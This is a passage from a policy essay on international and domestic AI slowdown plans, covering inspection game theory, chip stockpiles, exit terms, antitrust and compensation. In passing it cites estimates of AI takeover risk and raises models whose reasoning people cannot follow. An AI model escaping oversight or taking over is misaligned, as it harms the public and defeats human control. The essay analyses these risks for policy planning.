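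Gan then asks whether inspections could deter cheating and still be acceptable to both countries. In the model, each country values survival at 1 and control of the most powerful AI at another 4, which the two split equally unless one breaks out. If both pause, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and pausing subtracts 0.2, so each scores 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the chance is 40% and development subtracts 0.8, so each scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. A country that breaks out scores 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond.

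If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both race. Let *P* be the chance of that. Cheating doesn't pay if

*P* × 1.0 + (1 − *P*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

so *P* must be at least 32%. Inspectors who have less time must search harder to reach the same 32%. With Gan's assumed prices, each country's bill is about 10.34 divided by the number of months available. A country will pay at most 1.5, since beyond that it would do better by racing.

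| Month of the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of inspections | Score for keeping the deal | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

At month 18, inspectors have 7.1 months to find a secret project. Giving them a 32% chance of finding it reduces each country's benefit from the deal by 10.34 / 7.1, or 1.46, to 1.04. Both countries start to prefer racing at month 18.9, and by month 24 the same chance reduces the benefit by 1.80. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, that date comes earlier, at month 10.9. A promise by both countries to do equal amounts of safety research, checked by the same inspectors, delays it to month 25.5, because the pause becomes safer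 and therefore worth more.

The deal is more fragile between equals. If a secret project would need 12 months at the start to gain a decisive lead over an equal rival, then after *d* months of pause it needs

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12))

months. That is 7.0 months after one year and 3.9 after two, and cooperation fails at month 12.4. This is awkward for Plan A, which attracts China by offering a tie. Plan A's pause from 2035 to 2040 would also last 60 months. On the other hand, its chip stock would grow more slowly in those years than Gan assumes, doubling perhaps every 18 months. Adjusting Gan's formula for that, with everything else unchanged, gives a deal between equals about 31 months.

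Gan chose the values and prices for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. Some of the choices also favor the deal. With a 32% chance of detection, a secret project would succeed 68% of the time, which a nervous government would hardly accept. Cutting the project's chance of success to 10% would cost each country about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what the deal is worth. The model also leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn. But it treats the follower overtaking a frozen leader as decisive, even though in the same calibration the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced AI first.

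Gan's most troubling result comes from a version of the model in which racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. A country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable and inspections don't deter cheating. About six months of safety research lowers the risk of racing enough to make the threat believable, but the deal then holds only until month 10.4. Fear of AI may lead governments to sign an agreement but also make them reluctant to punish whoever breaks it.

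### The chips that Plan A would build up

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quantifies Tom Davidson's objection to the buildup of chips under Plan A. The world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes AI improve itself about five times faster. A leap to superintelligence that would have taken a year without the deal would then take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

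These figures extrapolate a long way from a rough guess. The AI Futures Project gives a range of 3.5 to 8 for the speed-up from each tenfold increase, but even at 3.5, a year would shrink to less than three days by 2040. Companies could also switch immediately to the training methods that regulators had banned, because Plan A makes them publish their research. If racing today would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster race later is hardly worse, but if the risk today is 10%, a failed Plan A could raise it a great deal.

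Plan A is meant to solve this by making the chips easy to destroy. American data centres built after the deal would be in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. The chips would need regular permission signals from the other side to keep working. Each country would also keep a smaller reserve of chips, sized to match the balance of power before the deal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, argues that a country leaving the deal could destroy its own data centres abroad, without anyone needing to launch a missile.

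Davidson doubts that either side could detect a breach and destroy the chips within days, before the cheating side had copied its best models elsewhere. He doubts even more that either side would choose to. If the United States cheated in 2040, China would have to sacrifice its own data centres to stop it. Chip factories and robots could soon replace the data centres, so they would have to be destroyed too, along with most of the physical economy. China would also come out weaker, because under the deal it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but its reserve would be only a tenth the size of the American one. Davidson suggests, among other fixes, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval. That is hard to reconcile with what Trump and Xi agreed in November about military decisions, and the Senate seems unlikely to approve it.

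### Limiting chips instead

Davidson leans towards having governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software, which is the reverse of Plan A. In Gan's model, this would keep the time available to respond from shrinking, since only growth in compute shortens it. A chip limit is also easier to undo than a chip surplus, because governments that found the limit too strict could allow more chips later, but they would be very reluctant to scrap trillions of dollars' worth already built. The limit would also already have supporters among the towns that voted against data centres.

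The case against limiting chips is mainly about safety. Developers with plenty of chips can run large models that reason in readable text, but a shortage may push them towards more efficient models whose reasoning people cannot follow. Software is also easier to steal than a data centre. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives both as reasons to let the number of chips grow. A limit would also make hidden chips more valuable, because a secret stock too small to matter beside a huge legal one could be dangerous if the legal stock were small.

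A chip limit alone would eventually stop working. Scher and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer would need about 1/243 as much after five years and 1/59,000 after ten, and inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues also discuss scrapping existing chips and the factories that make them, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose a milder plan so that people could keep using current AI.

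A chip limit looks more durable than Plan A's build-up. Plan A depends on a government ruining its own economy within days of an alarm, perhaps under a president who never supported the deal. If a deal with fewer chips broke down, leaders would not have to act as drastically. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall, and the AI Futures Project has asked for more work on a version of Plan A that limits compute.

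### Ending the deal on purpose

If a slowdown has no stated end, governments may fear being bound forever, and opponents can say that its supporters never meant to lift it. A fixed end date, like the one on which New START expired, removes that fear. But Finke notes that companies confident that a deal would lapse could spend its last years preparing to race, and that everyone who wanted it to end could coordinate their efforts around the date.

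Governments could instead agree on conditions for raising the limits, but past treaties offer little help. Finke examined agreements on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, the climate and ozone, and found that none defined success. They mainly set rules for leaving early. Each condition Finke considers for AI has a weakness. A panel of experts might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments that appointed it. A period without AI accidents is easy to measure but provides little evidence about stronger systems, and anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident.

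Finke recommends putting limits in place immediately and letting a new organisation spend five years working out the conditions for relaxing them. If governments then disagreed about the conditions, they could extend the deal by two years or end it. This postpones the hardest argument until people know more. But a government that wanted to race could end the deal by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing the extension. If the deal began in 2029, the five years would end in 2034, just before the strictest phase of a plan like Plan A.

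MIRI's draft instead sets open-ended limits, which stay until developers have, for example, a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broad agreement that their methods work. Members review the deal every three years, but only a council led by the United States and China can amend it, and only by consensus. A deadlock would therefore leave the limits in force. That makes the deal much harder to weaken over time, though a country that could not get an amendment might leave instead.

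#### Leaving early

A notice period gives the other members time to negotiate or prepare before a country leaves. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The concern is that members would need to leave quickly if a country outside the deal were catching up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

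Scher and colleagues want countries to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, to protect those that remain. During that year, the departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The others could still attack its AI projects after it left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the precedents they found, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The clause might keep a small country from leaving, but it is difficult to see who would make the United States or China hand over its chips. A notice period of any length also helps only if the departing country keeps admitting inspectors until it ends.

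### Giving people a reason to defend it

Exit rules have little effect on whether a new government wants to leave. Research on domestic reforms is more useful on that question. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Eric Patashnik said that policies last when they create groups with a stake in them, lead firms and consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken their opponents. Later politicians may then leave a policy alone even if they would never have adopted it.

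After Congress voted to deregulate airlines in 1978, it abolished the board that had set fares and routes. Airlines rebuilt their networks for open competition, and few could easily have gone back. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special breaks in return for lower rates, but the committees and lobbyists that had produced the old breaks remained, and Congress soon began adding new ones.

A slowdown could create investments of this kind. Plan A includes tradable permits for building compute, much like the pollution permits that American power companies have traded since the 1990s. A company that had paid billions for permits would lose that money if the government dropped the cap, so it might defend the cap unless it expected to earn more from an unrestricted race. Permits would help the policy last partly by favouring the companies that already held them, which is what critics of regulatory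 capture object to.

Shared benefits could also give voters a stake in the slowdown. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how President Lyndon Johnson expected older Americans to mobilise to protect Medicare once they had it, and the programme has been a great political success. Plan A's dividend could create a similar group from 2033. However, according to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend is tied to the amount of compute. Voters would get more money, at least for a while, if the government allowed more chips and stronger AI, and a candidate could promise that. The dividend might therefore build more support for AI growth than for the cap. Governments could instead fund the dividend by selling permits, so that abolishing the cap would also end the payments.

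#### Inspectors and agencies

Permanent agencies can help later governments remember why a deal was made. A president elected in 2036 may know little about why a predecessor signed it, but career inspectors would know what they had found and which violations they had stopped. They could publish some of this to make the deal's benefits easier to see. They would also have a reason to defend the deal, since their jobs and budgets would depend on it. Putting the deal into domestic law helps for similar reasons. The Deep Cuts Commission considers binding treaties the most stable form of arms control, and notes that the ABM Treaty guided American missile defence policy for more than two decades before the United States withdrew.

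Researchers who lost their work could organise opposition to the slowdown or start secret projects. MIRI's draft cites a centre that governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $1 million a year to work on safety or narrow AI would cost $5 billion a year, less than 1% of what the five largest investors in AI were on course to spend in 2026.

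Agencies can't save a deal that leaders have given up on. The INF Treaty's standing commission for complaints failed to resolve the dispute over Russian cheating. Presidents can also appoint inspectors who won't do the job, which outsiders would struggle to notice until a rival complained.

### Penalties that governments would use

Penalties are meant to deter cheating. Under MIRI's draft, a member that broke the rules could face closer monitoring or lose chips. It could also face the same sanctions and last-resort attacks as non-members. Under the draft, countries should not treat a proportionate attack as aggression, but a country whose data centre had just been bombed probably would.

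The United States and China, the deal's two most powerful members, would also be the hardest to punish. Members could request up to 20 inspections of suspicious sites in any country each year, with access within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and both countries would sit on it, so either could block inspections of its own sites. Each would still learn about the other from its own spies and the permanent inspectors, so a refusal would at least look suspicious.

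Davidson's and Gan's work points to a similar weakness in the largest penalties, which hurt the country that imposes them. Threats of smaller penalties would be easier to believe. For example, a country's compute allowance could automatically fall after an unexplained power cut at a monitoring station on its territory, and stay lower until inspectors had checked the site. A government could impose that penalty without risking a war or a race, and do so again the next month.

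### A short slowdown or an open-ended halt

The AI Futures Project wants to use the slowdown to make AI trustworthy enough to help manage what comes next, before the deal breaks down. Besides the roughly even chance of a breakdown within ten years, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives about a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the deal. It concludes that time matters less than how much safety work gets done, and that a badly run pause could use up political support without making AI any safer. A plan with visible milestones might also be easier to defend to voters than an indefinite wait.

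Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how long the job will take. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short, and that leaders could end a longer one early. Stopping at a lower level of AI also makes cheating slower. Under Plan A, vast numbers of expert-level systems would already be running when the pause began, and a country that broke the deal could immediately use them for AI research. Under MIRI's halt, it would have to build them first. MIRI's halt would also give governments less to police, because once such systems exist, inspectors must check what people use them for as well as what companies train.

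A short slowdown is more likely to reach its planned end because it has fewer elections and crises to survive. But it stays short only if the safety research succeeds on time. If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, the governments in Plan A would have to lift the limits anyway or begin an open-ended halt with far more chips and much stronger AI than MIRI's halt would have allowed. MIRI's halt would probably be less likely to collapse in any given year, at least early on. But keeping it for decades would mean policing research the whole time, and the public might stop tolerating that before the technical problems were solved. Many of the terms that would help a slowdown last, such as scarce chips, no end date and serious consequences for leaving, would also make governments less willing to sign it.

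## Versions of a slowdown that cost less politically

A government that would refuse a decade-long treaty might accept something weaker. Each politically easier version avoids a particular obstacle, such as the need for China's consent, but most also gain less time.

### Regulating at home first

The United States could slow its own companies now and negotiate with China later. This wouldn't require China's signature, foreign inspectors or the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four ways to do this and suggests starting with the simplest, a temporary pause. The government could enforce a pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

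A looser rule would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving about 5% for making AI more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so a company that used the safety share to improve its models would bear the full expense and give its competitors the results. Another rule would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. The most ambitious rule would cap each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors.

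The group's example of such a cap is a risk of roughly 1% a month for each company. Over 17 months, three companies at that level would together run about a 40% risk of an AI takeover. In the example, that is the lowest risk the United States could reach while staying ahead of China, and the risk at full speed would be 75%. Officials could also use risk estimates to punish a company they disliked, whereas a fixed share of compute applies to every company equally.

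Domestic rules could slow AI development for "at most a year or so", the group estimates. American models are only four to eight months ahead, but Chinese developers learn so much from them that they would need about a year to catch up if America halted, twice as long as Scher and colleagues estimate. Congress could relax the rules if China came close, which partly answers the fear of losing the race. But the slowdown would then last only as long as the American lead, whereas Lifland thinks making the danger very small would take many years. A president would also still have to want the slowdown.

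### Limits that wait for a trigger

People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous might still agree on what to do if it proves to be. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that the government define in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff to serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer. Sceptics could support this because they don't expect companies to cross the threshold.

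The plan would not slow AI before the trigger, and may not slow it much afterwards. IFP notes that AI could still improve much faster under the plan than it does today. Someone would also have to decide that the trigger had been reached, at a time when AI was more profitable than ever. The AI Futures Project warns that a government waiting for AI to fully automate coding might change its mind. By the time officials agreed that AI had reached that point, it might also have passed more dangerous ones. A law that imposed limits automatically would help, because opponents would then need the votes to stop them.

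Staged limits avoid the need to decide on a slowdown all at once. The blog post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor. For 10 days, the developer could use the model only for safety tests, and the wait could later rise to 90 days.

Safety is another argument for slowing down late. Felipecalerof argues that time is most useful just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study systems close to the ones they fear and get the most help from AI. An early pause may use up months, and public patience, before researchers can make the best use of that time. But nobody knows exactly when that period begins, so a government that waits for it could miss it.

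### Preparing now

Preparing for a slowdown requires the least from politicians. IFP wants at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, roughly what the five largest investors in AI were on course to spend every hour in 2026. It also proposes a consortium to develop verification tools and a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies try out a rule reserving 5–20% of their compute for safety research while the government chooses and vets auditors. Officials could also train the people needed to inspect whole labs.

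These preparations mainly shorten the wait between a crisis and a working system of controls. They don't slow AI by themselves or win over anyone who opposes a limit. They also go out of date. Scher and colleagues say their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI would weaken it.

Some preparations could make a deal harder to reach. IFP's list includes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and gain time. Such controls are also a major reason Beijing distrusts American proposals.

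### Coalitions of middle powers

Countries other than the United States and China supply much of what frontier AI needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory used with them. In principle, a few governments could restrict these supplies without waiting for the United States or China to agree to slow down.

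Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so the United States could retaliate severely. Even a successful cutoff would slow growth in computing power without stopping AI development, because existing chips would keep running and algorithms would keep improving. The European Union also has leverage through access to its market, but a company might keep its strongest models out of Europe and still use them for research elsewhere.

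The landmine ban is a discouraging precedent because Canada led the negotiations but the United States, China and Russia did not join. A coalition could still do useful work on a smaller scale. IFP suggests that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop risk guidelines and the technical capacity for verification. Washington and Beijing might also admit these countries' inspectors more readily than each other's. These measures would probably do little to delay AI development directly.

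### What one company can do

A company can slow itself down without any vote or negotiation. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after transferring dozens earlier.

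The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about an hour and a half for each day of postponement. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

Postponing the training run has so little effect because research continues. According to felipecalerof, final training runs use only about 10% of the compute that companies spend on research and development. While Anthropic waits, its researchers can keep testing better methods with the help of its existing models. The January run can then use those methods, so the new model arrives later but is better than it would have been. Moving staff away from model-building may slow Anthropic more than the postponement does.

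A waiting period slows AI progress more, because it applies to every new model and restricts the research itself. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Companies would still lose little time, since they could keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse.

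In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the blogger StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true of product release dates. Yet investors did not seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

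Companies have also slowed down in response to incidents. Altman said the Hugging Face breach in July forced OpenAI to pause its training, Axios reports. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic similarly says that a pause would hold only if the leading companies joined and could show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

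### The antitrust obstacle

A company can lawfully delay its own model, but rivals that agree to slow down together may break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between competitors to produce less is a standard example. Customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses.

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on September 12, when Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to companies asking the government for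 regulation.

The plaintiffs will have to prove that the leaders made an agreement, because sharing an opinion is legal. They may also struggle to show that anything slowed down. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and that the Trump administration dismissed the request as digging a moat against competitors. Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to pass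 an exemption as part of defence legislation (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Experts disagree about how much antitrust law needs to change. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour a bill to ensure that it does not deter legitimate security work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Most experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

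Antitrust guidance may be enough for companies that want to share safety tests. It would be less likely to protect a joint halt to training, which directly limits what customers can buy. An exemption would make an agreement legal but leave each company tempted to cheat. A law requiring every company to slow down would deal with both problems, but Congress would have to pass it.

### Paying the losers

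Compensation could weaken opposition, but investors stand to lose far more than a government could pay. At the end of 2025, Nvidia alone was worth more than $4 trillion. If a slowdown halved its value, fully compensating shareholders would cost more than $2 trillion, about 400 times what the Montreal Protocol's fund has collected. American courts would probably not require compensation, since they rarely treat a regulation as a seizure of property just because it lowers a company's value.

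A slowdown would face less political opposition if it let companies keep earning. Under the rule reserving 70% of compute for customers, AI companies could keep selling their existing models, and chip makers would still have buyers. Investors who had paid for the prospect of superintelligence would still lose money. Chip makers would do much worse under a cap on the number of chips.

Regions would be easier to compensate. When Germany decided in 2020 to end coal power by 2038, it promised up to €40 billion to coal regions and €4.35 billion to the two main lignite companies. A similar fund could replace lost tax revenue in places that depend on data centres. Some towns have already voted to keep data centres out and would need no payment.

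The cost of a pause to the whole economy depends mostly on what AI would otherwise have achieved. Furman's estimates imply that losing the current boom would reduce GDP by about 0.6%, or slightly under $200 billion a year, not counting future growth. If stronger AI would have added half a percentage point to growth each year, a ten-year halt would leave the economy about 5% smaller than it could have been, and the lost output would add up to more than a quarter of a year's GDP.

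The AI Futures Project expects AI to bring explosive growth, which would make the loss from a slowdown far larger. In its list of further work on Plan A, the group asks for a model of how different slowdown plans would affect AI companies' valuations and profit margins. Governments would need such a model to decide whom to compensate and how much.

### Why easier versions tend to be weaker

| Version | Obstacle it avoids | Obstacle it leaves | Delay |
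|---|---|---|---|
| **Domestic rules first** | China's consent | The president and Congress | About a year at most |
| **Trigger-based limits** | Doubts about whether AI is dangerous | Agreement that the trigger has been reached | None before the trigger |
| **Preparation** | Missing tools after a crisis | Opposition to any limit | None directly |
| **Middle-power coalition** | Waiting for Washington and Beijing | Dependence on the United States | Probably small |
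| **One company's delay** | Any vote or negotiation | Competition | Days to weeks |

The trade-off is hard to avoid because many opponents object to the delay itself. A plan that lets companies keep improving AI at nearly the same speed will annoy fewer opponents, but it will give researchers little extra time.

Governments could also reduce the danger by getting AI companies to move computing power from serving customers to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that does this, mostly early on. In the model, the change cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower, without delaying AI. Reducing capability research as well improves the result by no more than one percentage point. These numbers are illustrative. The policy would also have political costs, because customers would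 have to accept worse service.

### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

Supporters of modest limits hope to build on them. The AI Futures Project argues that early pacing sets a precedent and teaches officials how to pace development. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice. Climate policy offers some evidence for this view. In *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015), Jonas Meckling and colleagues found that governments had often supported green industries before they put a price on carbon. The earlier policies created companies with a reason to want stricter climate policy.

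The opposing worry, as with the White House accord, is that a small step replaces a larger one. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and likens Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. The AI Futures Project itself warns that a poorly run system of risk assessments could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

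The 1963 nuclear test ban was a partial measure that weakened demand for a full ban. It moved American and Soviet tests underground, which removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and both countries kept testing for more than 25 years. The Montreal Protocol also began as a partial measure, but it became stricter because substitutes improved and governments could tighten the treaty. A legal waiting period that an agency can lengthen is more likely to grow than a voluntary one that a company can drop.

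A small step may weaken support for stronger limits unless leaders explain how little it will achieve. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could choose a nearly painless energy policy instead. The effect disappeared when people learned how little the painless policy would achieve. Telling voters that a six-week delay gains two or three days might similarly protect support for stronger limits.
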